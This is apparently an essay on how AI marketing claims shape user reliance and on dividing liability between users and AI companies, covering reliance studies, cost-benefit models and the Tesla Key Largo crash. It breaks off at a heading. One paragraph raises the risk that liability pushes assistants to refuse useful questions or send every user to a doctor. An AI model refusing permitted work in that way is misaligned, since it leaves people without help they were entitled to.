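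Singer and Jenness also summarise a German simulator study from 2018 that found more dangerous effects. Drivers who had read material promoting trust in an automated car looked away from the road for longer, were slower to respond in an emergency and were more likely to crash than those who had read material lowering trust.

Experience sometimes corrects a false impression. In another simulator study that Singer and Jenness describe, people who read an overstated account of a cruise-control system trusted it less after each drive and ended up trusting it least of all the groups. But in Singer and Jenness's own study, drivers often became more confident after using the system, even about situations it could not handle. The results may differ because drivers learn about a limit only when they encounter it.

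### Claims about chatbots

Chatbot users often don't find out that an answer was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects reliance. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions alone and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the correct assistant 67 per cent of the time and the incorrect one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the incorrect assistant persuaded people 48 per cent of the time and the correct one 38 per cent.

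Reliance in these experiments started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. An inflated first impression could therefore last a long time in medicine or law, where a patient, for example, may get no feedback until they fall ill.

It is less clear whether advertising creates that first impression. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on AI advice when researchers described the system as more accurate. But those systems gave advice in fixed forms, such as a choice between two options. Jones and colleagues say no research on persuasion by language models has systematically varied the system's stated accuracy.

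Two older studies, in which people tried to spot deceptive writing with a machine's help, differ on whether stating the machine's accuracy raises trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), it raised trust in the machine's predictions even when the stated figure was only 50 per cent. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained that figure as a frequency (the number of correct predictions out of a total). In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust.

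*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against the link between marketing and reliance. In the study, 604 people watched either a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. They then answered factual questions with the help of a fictional model. The companion video made people attribute more mental abilities to language models, but all four groups gave the same answer as the model 74 to 77 per cent of the time. However, the machine video made people less likely to accept self-contradictory answers. The videos didn't differ in their claims about accuracy, so the study only indirectly tests the effect of advertisements that promise expert answers.

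A marketer could also argue that people expect AI to help them regardless of what any one company says. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who believed an AI was helping them with word puzzles expected to do better, although they got no help. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) found similarly high expectations even when researchers described the AI negatively. If people already expect this much, a single advertisement may add little, though the industry's claims as a whole could partly explain those expectations.

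One recent result fits the theory that people check a tool less when they are confident in it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its recommendation (a correlation of 0.43) and less likely to use the underlying evidence (−0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations are moderate at best, and something else about the participants could explain both the trust and the checking. Trust ratings alone are even weaker evidence because they don't necessarily measure what people do, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cautions.

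In the most useful experiment, researchers would tell some users that an assistant is as accurate as an expert, tell others nothing, and compare how often each group checks the assistant's answers. Without such a study, the patient or the lawyer in the opening example could show only that an advertisement plausibly affected them, unless they had personal evidence that it did, such as messages from the time. The FTC could act on the same advertisement without this evidence.

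### The assistant's manner

An assistant's tone can make it seem competent even if its advertising is modest. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 450 people for *REL-A.I* and reported that polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" made people see a model as more competent and rely on its answers 30 per cent more.

The paper's earlier version suggests that the greeting itself had a much smaller effect. In *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game in which they saw only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I believe it's...". They could rely on the hidden answer and lose points if it was wrong, or look it up later for no points. One model began half of its replies with a greeting, and the other never did. The greetings raised reliance by an average of 1.7 per cent. In that version, the 30 per cent was a gap between users who differed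 in how competent they thought the greeting model was, and the greeting was not the only possible reason for those opinions. The published version includes more studies, which may have found larger effects, but the 30 per cent figure doesn't show that a greeting alone raises reliance by that much.

### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, and many now add links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both features with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight hard factual questions after seeing a fictional model's answer to each one. The model was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with clickable sources, or with both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model.

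| What came with the answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with the wrong answers in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten points, as a good safeguard should. But most of that drop disappeared when an explanation came with the sources, as it does in many chatbots.

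Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70 per cent of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, compared with 83 per cent of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance in three of the twelve explanations, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Companies could have their software check explanations for contradictions and point them out.

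Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the model was wrong, people answered correctly 37 per cent of the time if they clicked on a source, compared with 24 per cent if they had links but ignored them. Most of the answers were still wrong even when people clicked, although the links generally led to accurate information. People also spent about a minute longer on a question when they opened a source. Clicking may not explain the difference in accuracy, because people who click may be more careful anyway.

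Sources can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors, who answered case questions without AI and then with it, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with AI. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer 92 per cent of the time if the AI's advice had no supporting citation, but only 35 per cent if it had one. The doctors themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, so they may have seen support where they already found the advice persuasive, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

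The two studies are compatible if a source's effect depends on whether it exposes the error. An accurate page on Brazil's population contradicts a wrong answer, but when a real court decision seems to support a false statement of law, a lawyer has to read it closely to find the error. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. A legal research tool would therefore do more good by showing the exact passage it relied on than by listing case names.

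Some evidence supports making the check that easy. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot for data analysis whose citations open the steps and results behind a claim. The citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less so. The experiments measured only how accurate the claims seemed, not what people did with them.

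### "I'm not sure, but"

An assistant can also express doubt in its answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time, and everyone could use any other source. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". For another, the doubt was impersonal, as in "It's not clear, but...".

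Having the AI express doubt in the first person reduced people's agreement with it from 80.9 to 74.8 per cent and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9 to 72.8 per cent. Impersonal wording had weaker effects, which could be due to chance. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34 per cent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 per cent of those that didn't. Few experiments on general disclaimers have found that they make people check more.

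The researchers assigned the assistant's expressions of doubt at random, so the phrases didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by making people more careful, and phrases that appeared mainly on wrong answers should work better. But people who had no AI at all got 74.2 per cent right and finished faster, so with an AI this unreliable, the expressions of doubt did little more than offset the harm of using it.

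Expressing doubt in the first person also lowered people's desire to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but impersonal wording did not. A company that wanted to keep customers happy would probably choose the impersonal wording, even though it protects them less.

### Describing where a system fails

A targeted warning can cover a whole category of questions that the system answers badly. Blanchard and colleagues consider this approach promising, based partly on a 2023 study by Cabrera and others. In three kinds of task, people who had read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail were better at catching its errors and deciding when to rely on it. Such evidence is still limited, and Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely people check answers on high-risk and low-risk topics in the same experiment.

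Targeted warnings have an advantage over general disclaimers because checking takes time. Suppose an assistant gives a lawyer 100 answers, five of them wrong, and each takes five minutes to check. If a general disclaimer leads the lawyer to check everything, she spends 500 minutes finding five errors, or 100 minutes per error. If the assistant marks 20 answers that include four of the errors, and she checks only those, she spends 25 minutes per error. But if it marks 20 answers at random, they will include one error on average, and she will again spend 100 minutes to find it.

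*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several aids for people making decisions with AI advice. Showing the AI's confidence in each suggestion helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. A chart of the AI's past performance did not help, perhaps because, like an advertised accuracy figure, it didn't show which suggestions were wrong.

### Making users think first

A company can also make users do some work before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people wait for the AI's suggestion, ask for it, or commit to their own choice first. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but people least liked the designs that were most effective.

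Jones and colleagues' results suggest that committing to an answer first offers limited protection against a chatbot that argues back. All their participants did this, yet without feedback they still gave in to the consistently wrong assistant about half the time. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped this step, so committing first may still have helped somewhat. People who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort resisted persuasion best. If extra thinking mainly protects people who already like to think, it will do less for the users who most need help.

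Added effort is easier to justify for some users than for others. A short delay before a drug-interaction answer barely inconveniences a patient. But a lawyer who asks a hundred questions a day would lose much of the time the tool was supposed to save, and might start clicking through the extra step without thinking.

### When models don't know they are wrong

The usefulness of warnings on individual answers depends on how reliably a model's internal confidence drops when it is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues rewrote models' explanations to match the models' internal confidence, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the rewriting could not flag a wrong answer in which the model's confidence was high. The clinic's assistant answered the ibuprofen question without hedging, and if its internal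 confidence was also high, a warning based on that confidence would not have appeared.

Lowering the threshold for a warning catches more errors but also marks more correct answers. By the figures in Yona and colleagues' simulation, a company that marked doubtful answers instead of withholding them would have to put warnings on about half of the model's correct answers to make errors rare among the unmarked ones. Users would then have good reason to ignore the warnings. They might also trust the unmarked answers more, including the wrong ones.

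A company can partly avoid this problem by testing its product. If tests show that the assistant often misses drug interactions, the company can put a warning on every answer about them, however confident the model is. This works best for narrow categories, because a warning on every medical answer would soon be as familiar as a general disclaimer. It also requires the company to admit a specific weakness in a product it advertises as expert. People liked the most protective designs least in Buçinca's experiment, and first-person doubt made participants less willing to use the system in Kim's. A company that adopts such measures when its competitors don't may therefore lose customers to an assistant that sounds more certain.

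## Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Checking AI output for errors takes users' time, and testing and redesigning the AI costs the company money. Economists who study accident law ask which party can prevent the harm at the least expense, and would generally make that party pay when harm occurs. In the opening example, that party might be either the user or the company.

### The Hand formula and the cheapest cost avoider

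The best-known rule for weighing precautions against accidents comes from a lawsuit by the owner of a sunken barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew cast off a line in New York harbour, and six barges soon broke adrift. A tanker's propeller tore a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank.

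In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand defined a barge owner's duty using the probability of an accident (P), the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A party is careless if it fails to take those precautions when B is less than P × L. Hand accepted that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", but held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. Courts mostly apply the formula to defendants, but Hand applied it to the party that had suffered the loss, and it suits both users who didn't check an AI's output and companies that didn't test the AI.

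In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), as summarised by Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi proposed that accident law, apart from doing justice, should minimise the total of accident losses, both sides' prevention costs, the cost of running the legal system and the cost of spreading losses through insurance. The cheapest cost avoider is the party that can reduce the sum of accident losses and prevention costs at least expense. To identify this party, Calabresi imagined that the loss falls on someone at random, who may pay anybody else to behave more safely. The cheapest cost avoider is the person it would be most worthwhile to pay.

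Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this idea into a test for courts. Under the Hand formula, a judge or jury must decide whether a precaution was worth its cost. Under their test, the court decides only which party was better placed to make that judgment and act on it. That party bears the loss even if it behaved reasonably. If one party knows more but the other can act more easily, the court has to weigh these advantages. This will often happen with AI tools. For example, a company may know how often its assistant misses drug interactions, while only the patient knows which medicines they have at home.

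Calabresi and Hirschoff also explain how blaming the injured person can waste money. Suppose a company could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the user could prevent it for $50. Under the rule in most states at the time, a careless user could recover no damages, so the company might not spend the $5. It would expect the user either to prevent the accident or to lose the case. If the user does prevent it, that costs $45 more than necessary.

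### Care on both sides

Since both the company and the user can take care, the quantity to minimise is:

total cost = company's care + user's care + (probability of harm × loss)

Harm becomes less likely when either the user or the company takes more care. But the cheapest combination of precautions may involve only one of them, because if a user already catches nearly every error, the company's improvements prevent little additional harm.

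In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) analysed a model of this kind in which people also choose how much of a risky activity to do. Drivers who pay only for accidents they cause carelessly will drive carefully but too much, because they ignore the harm from accidents that care doesn't prevent. If drivers instead pay for every accident unless the pedestrian was careless, they choose the right mileage, but pedestrians walk too much. Shavell proved that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can get all of these decisions right, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. For AI tools, a court would have to judge whether it matters more that companies answer fewer dangerous questions or that users ask fewer of them.

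Shavell's results on sellers and customers apply more directly to false claims. If diners know the average risk of food poisoning but can't tell which restaurants have safer kitchens, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals. Without liability, no restaurant then has a reason to improve. Unsupported accuracy claims put AI companies in much the same position. If one company can advertise 98 per cent accuracy without testing for it, a rival that has spent money on real accuracy looks no better to customers.

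Liability rules also differ in how much they depend on customers judging risk correctly. If sellers pay only for losses caused by their carelessness, customers bear the rest and will buy too much if they underestimate those losses. If sellers pay for every loss, as under strict liability, the price includes the expected cost of accidents, so customers buy the right amount even if they are wrong about the risk. This is a good argument for strict liability where marketing has misled people. But it assumes that only the seller can take care, and it works only for losses that money can compensate. Someone who underestimates a risk of death will still take more of that risk than they would if they knew how large it was.

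### A worked example

Hand had warned in an earlier case that courts can rarely put numbers on these quantities. The figures in this example are invented, but they show how much depends on the cost of checking.

Suppose 2 per cent of an assistant's answers are wrong and following a wrong answer costs $2,000. The expected loss is then $40 per answer followed. A lawyer can check an answer for $5 and catches 90 per cent of errors. The company can cut the error rate to 0.5 per cent by spending $10 an answer. A patient can catch as many errors as the lawyer, but only by seeing a doctor, which costs $60 in fees and time.

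| Who takes care | Total cost per answer, lawyer | Total cost per answer, patient |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $40 | $40 |
| The user checks every answer | $9 | $64 |
| The company improves the assistant | $20 | $20 |
| Both | $16 | $71 |
| The company marks risky answers and the user checks those | $7.30 | $12.80 |

If the lawyer checks everything, the checking costs $5 and an expected loss of $4 remains, for a total of $9. If only the company acts, it spends $10 and an expected loss of $10 remains, for a total of $20. If both act, the company spends $10 to prevent only $3 of further loss. The lawyer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider if the choice is between checking every answer and improving the assistant. For the patient, checking every answer costs more than the errors do, so the company should act alone.

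The last row adds a targeted warning. For $1 an answer, the company marks a tenth of the answers, and these contain 95 per cent of the errors. The lawyer's checks now cost an average of 50 cents an answer. Errors that the checks miss in marked answers cost another $3.80, and errors in unmarked answers cost $2, which brings the total to $7.30. The patient's checks cost an average of $6, for a total of $12.80. Nearly one marked answer in five is wrong, so even a $60 check is easily worthwhile. Both totals depend on the marks finding the errors, and evidence on targeted warnings is still limited. If the company marked answers at random, the totals would be $37.90 and $43.40.

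The size of the loss matters as much as the cost of checking. If a wrong answer costs $200, the expected loss is $4, and neither the lawyer's check nor the company's improvement is worth paying for. If a wrong answer costs $20,000, as a serious bleed easily could, and the company can't mark risky answers, it is cheapest for both the user and the company to take care. The total cost is then $25 in the lawyer's case and $80 in the patient's.

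### The argument for each side

The argument for leaving the loss with the user runs roughly as follows:

1. Users know what depends on an answer, and the company usually doesn't.
2. They can check an answer, or do without it, for less than it would cost the company to prevent the error.
3. If they bear the loss, they will check when checking is worthwhile.
4. So the law should leave the loss with them.

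The argument for moving it to the company has different premises:

1. The company can find out how often its assistant is wrong and on which questions, and users can't.
2. One improvement protects every user, so it costs little per answer.
3. Many users can't check well, or won't.
4. The company can spread the remaining losses across all its customers through the price.
5. So the company should pay.

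Most of the economic literature summarised in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) supports holding the company liable. It generally identifies developers as the cheapest cost avoiders, and more clearly so the more they know relative to the operators of their systems. But Trout notes that scholars are unsure how much liability would discourage innovation.

Both arguments also leave out the deployer, in this case the clinic. The clinic knows which of its patients take warfarin and employs people who can recognise a dangerous answer. If a nurse could check answers as cheaply and as well as the lawyer in the example, the total would be $9 an answer, less than half the cost of improving the assistant. The clinic could then prevent the harm more cheaply than either the patient or the marketer, but only if the marketer had told it that the answers needed checking.

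### Whether users can do the checking

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested several of these premises on 1,298 British adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models from 2024, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search.

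When given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, which was worse than the control group, and were no better than that group at choosing what to do. Part of the problem was that people left important details out of their first message, as happened in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely.

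Participants also had trouble judging the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so they had hardly separated the right suggestions from the wrong ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

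These results also weaken the premise that users know the stakes. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. A lawyer knows that a false citation in a brief is serious, but the patient on warfarin didn't know that the question about ibuprofen was dangerous. The company doesn't know the patient's circumstances, but it can know that drug questions as a category are dangerous.

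The findings also weaken the company's claim to know its error rate. The models often scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about conditions that their users seldom identified, and tests with simulated patients predicted real users' results poorly. A company that measures only its model's exam results doesn't know how often its customers end up with the wrong answer. It could find out by testing with real people, as Bean and colleagues recommend, but an individual customer could not. The participants weren't really ill, and the exact figures are probably out of date because newer models make fewer mistakes. It is less clear whether newer models also help people recognise a correct suggestion.

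Professional training helps less than one might expect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

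Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others. If the planted errors did not affect scores on the three sound cases, the drop on the flawed cases was about twice the overall gap. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group that worked without AI, and its planted errors were far more frequent than errors from a good product would be, but it is still strong evidence against assuming that a trained user will catch most errors.

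Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

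People also defer to automated advice more as it becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is partly sensible, because a difficult check is often not worth the effort. But users are then likely to miss errors in advice that is hard to check, so a company's own care matters most for that advice.

None of this evidence concerns lawyers looking up citations, a much easier task than reading a mammogram. The lawyer in the worked example can still avoid the harm more cheaply than the company if the check catches more than 62.5 per cent of errors, and searching for a nonexistent case should reveal the error more often than that. But nobody knows what share of answers lawyers check. The company's $10 improvement saves $30 on an unchecked answer and $3 on a checked one, so it pays for itself if users check fewer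 than about three answers in four.

A company's ability to spread losses is a weaker reason to hold it liable than it first appears. The company can add a few cents to every subscription, which is easier to bear than one patient's hospital bill. But many patients and lawyers can also spread their losses, through health and malpractice insurance. And spreading a loss doesn't prevent it, so this ability is a better argument for compensating the patient than for treating the company as the cheapest cost avoider.

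### Whether correcting a false claim is cheaper than any check

The marketer can stop making claims it can't support, which costs very little. Suppose an advertisement persuades the lawyer that only one answer in a thousand is wrong, when the true figure is one in fifty. The lawyer expects a $5 check to prevent only $1.80 in losses, and so skips it. The total cost is then $40 an answer instead of $9, so the false claim has cost $31 an answer. A lawyer who knew the true figure would check, because checking is worthwhile at any error rate above about one in 360.

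Changing the advertisement costs almost nothing, but finding the true figure requires testing. A $100,000 test, spread over ten million answers, adds one cent to each. The correction would then pay for itself if it led users to check one more answer in every 3,100. The company may also lose sales that depended on a false belief. Those lost sales are no loss to society, but they are a real loss to the company and a reason not to expect it to correct the advertisement voluntarily.

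However, a true claim prevents harm only if it changes what somebody does. Even if the patient knows that 2 per cent of answers are wrong, checking every answer isn't worthwhile, because each check costs $60 and the expected loss is only $40. Knowing the error rate could still help the patient decide whether to ask at all. Someone who values an answer at $25 will ask if they think it is nearly always right, but not if they know that the expected loss is $40.

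Calabresi and Hirschoff argue that a bare percentage often doesn't help a customer decide whether to use a product. If a product causes 0.0001 per cent of users to lose a leg, customers who are told that figure still don't know whether they are in the group at risk, and they may have no good substitute. The manufacturer can look for a safer product, or for a companion test that tells customers whether they are at risk. Such a test might make the customer the cheapest cost avoider, provided that a close substitute exists. An AI assistant that asked about blood thinners before discussing painkillers would be providing such a test, and a pharmacist's advice is a close substitute for the assistant's.

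It is also unclear how many users a correction would reach, and how many of those would then check the AI's answers more often. Correcting an advertisement after it has raised people's confidence will probably prevent less harm than never making the claim.

Requiring true claims is therefore the easiest measure to justify, because it is worthwhile even if it changes very few decisions. It is cheaper than any check, but it can't replace the lawyer's check or the safeguard on the patient's question.

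### Objections to making the company pay

If the company always pays, users have less reason to check. In the worked example, a patient who expected full compensation would ignore the marks on risky answers. The company would then have to make the $10 improvement, and the total cost would be $20 instead of $12.80. But users would still have some reason to check, because money seldom fully compensates for a serious bleed, and a lawyer who files an invented case also risks losing their licence. Calabresi and Hirschoff would bar a careless victim's negligence claim only if the victim could have prevented the accident more cheaply than the injurer. Dividing the damages is a milder way to keep users careful.

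Liability could also make companies too cautious. A company that pays for wrong answers but not for missing ones may refuse useful questions or send everyone to a doctor. Bean and colleagues raise this possibility, though they found no significant evidence that people who had used the models judged their situation to be more urgent. Courts can also encourage too much caution by setting the standard of care too high. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that a company will meet an excessive standard if that costs less than taking sensible care and paying for the remaining accidents. In the patient's case, the company would spend nearly $20 an answer to escape liability, even if spending beyond the first $10 prevented almost no harm. Courts can limit this waste by taking into account the useful answers that a redesign would remove, as the American test for design defects already allows.

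Liability might drive free assistants out of the market, since their makers have no price to raise. An extra $20 an answer would end a free service, but most questions put to a general chatbot have trivial stakes. If only one question in a thousand carries the risks in the worked example, the expected loss averages four cents an answer, and the company could limit its expensive safeguards to the risky questions. Some small or charitable services might still close, and their users could be worse off. Calabresi and Hirschoff thought subsidies were a far better answer to such losses than denying liability.

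A company also can't always tell whether a lawyer or a patient is typing. An improvement that protects patients makes the product more expensive for lawyers, who need it less. A company can partly avoid this by selling separate products or by asking users what they want the answer for. If it sells one assistant to everybody, the earlier calculation applies to all users together, and the improvement is worth its price when more than about a quarter of the answers go unchecked, whether because lawyers are careless or because patients have no practical way to check.

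Liability has little effect on a company that can't pay. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets gives patients a million answers, which cause $40 million in expected losses. Improving the answers would cost $10 million, but the company can lose at most $5 million, so it has no financial reason to improve them. Trout recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI accidents partly for this reason and partly because the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risks. Ordinary wrong answers should be easier to insure than catastrophes because insurers would have past claims to learn from. If insurers based premiums on tested error rates, even a poor company would have a reason to improve.

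Lawsuits are expensive too, and Calabresi included their cost in the total. Strict liability probably leads to more claims than negligence does, but Schäfer and Schönenberger expect each claim to cost less to resolve, because nobody has to prove carelessness. Under either rule, few people will sue over a $2,000 loss. For small and scattered losses, a regulator that demands evidence before a marketing claim appears may make companies careful at lower cost than courts that award damages afterwards.

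Some critics object to choosing the liable party by cost at all. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, proposed comparing the risks that the parties impose on each other instead. On this view, people who expose others to much more risk than they face in return should compensate those they injure, unless they have an excuse. The patient exposes the marketer to no comparable risk, so fairness and cost both support the patient's claim.

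Fairness and cost can conflict in the lawyer's case. The lawyer could have caught the invented citation for a few dollars, so cost alone is a reason to leave the loss with the lawyer, even if the marketer lied about accuracy. Many people would find that unjust, and fraud law partly supports that view, since the victim of a lie can recover without having investigated. The client has a claim in fairness against both the lawyer and the marketer, because the client had no practical way to check the brief and no part in choosing the assistant.

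## Dividing one loss between the user and the company

A jury can find both the user and the company at fault and divide the loss between them by percentages, under a rule known as comparative fault. How much the injured person collects depends on the state's version of the rule, whether that person was the careless user or someone else, and who can pay.

### When the user is the victim

Suppose a wrong answer costs a user $100,000, and a jury finds the user 60 per cent at fault for not checking it and the company 40 per cent. Under pure comparative fault, which California and New York use, the user recovers $40,000. Most states deny recovery to anyone whose share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 per cent, depending on the state, so there the user gets nothing. The user also gets nothing in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, which keep the older rule of contributory negligence,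 under which any fault by the victim normally defeats a negligence claim.

| Rule | User 60% at fault | User 50% at fault | User 49% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $40,000 | $50,000 | $51,000 |
| 51 per cent bar | $0 | $50,000 | $51,000 |
| 50 per cent bar | $0 | $0 | $51,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues call these sudden drops "liability cliffs" in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). In a state with a 50 per cent bar, one percentage point of fault can change the user's recovery by $51,000, so evidence about marketing can matter a great deal. If jurors lower the user's share from 60 to 45 per cent because an advertisement promised expert answers, the user's recovery rises from $40,000 to $55,000 under the pure rule, and from nothing to $55,000 under either bar.

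Jurors have a legitimate reason to lower the user's share in this way. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment, they should consider how aware each party was of the risk and how closely its conduct was connected to the harm. A user who has heard that an assistant is as accurate as an expert is less aware of the risk than one who knows its error rate. If the company lied, most courts would not reduce the damages for the user's carelessness.

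### When a client or bystander is the victim

Suppose the same $100,000 loss falls on someone who did nothing wrong, such as a lawyer's client or a pedestrian. Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes only its own share, so the victim can collect $60,000 from the user and $40,000 from the company. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from either of them, though never more than $100,000 in total. A company that pays the full amount can try to recover $60,000 from the user. Some states compromise by making a party liable for the whole loss only if it bears most of the fault.

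| Rule | Most the victim can collect from the user | Most from the company | Total if the user can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $60,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint liability only above 50 per cent | $100,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The difference matters most when one party can't pay. If the user has no money, several liability leaves the victim $60,000 short, while joint and several liability makes the company cover the gap. The compromise does little for victims here because it makes the user owe the full amount, and the user is often the party with less money. A lawyer with malpractice insurance is an exception.

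These percentages help only if the victim has a valid claim against each party. The client in the opening example has a weak claim against the marketer because the client lost only money. If a state still let jurors assign 40 per cent of the fault to the marketer, several liability would cost the client $40,000. The patient is in a better position. If a jury put 10 per cent of a $100,000 loss on the patient, 50 on the clinic and 40 on the marketer, the patient could recover $90,000. The clinic and the marketer would each pay their share or, under joint and several liability, the patient could collect the full amount from whichever could pay.

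Dividing a loss also changes what prevention is worth to each party. In the worked example of an assistant that gets 2 per cent of answers wrong, a $10 improvement cut the expected loss on an unchecked answer from $40 to $10. A company that pays 40 per cent of every loss will make the improvement because it saves $12, but one that pays 33 per cent won't, because it saves only $9.90. The second company would save $13.20 if the improvement were enough to show that it took reasonable care, since it would then owe nothing for the remaining errors. But if juries routinely assign users a share of fault above the bar, the company pays nothing whether it improves the product or not.

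### The crash in Key Largo

One real case involves Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot steering. The system limited its own speed to 45 miles per hour on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake.

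McGee admitted that watching for stop signs was his job and that he would have seen the junction clearly if he had looked up. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which suspended Autopilot because he wasn't paying attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. He had already received one strikeout on the drive that ended in the crash. Yet he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

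The evidence that marketing gave McGee this belief was mixed. Before he bought the car, Tesla had stated in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In a 2017 talk, its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, and he didn't think Musk had influenced his purchase. He had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of drivers with their hands off the wheel. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* attributes McGee's belief to Tesla's marketing more confidently than this record supports.

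Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled for Tesla on negligent misrepresentation but let the claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed, according to Midpage (2025), a legal research service. Marketing was still relevant to the design claim because Florida courts, like California's, use a consumer-expectation test. So an injured person who can't prove the user relied on a particular ad may still be able to use the ad to show what buyers expected.

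### What Tesla could have done differently

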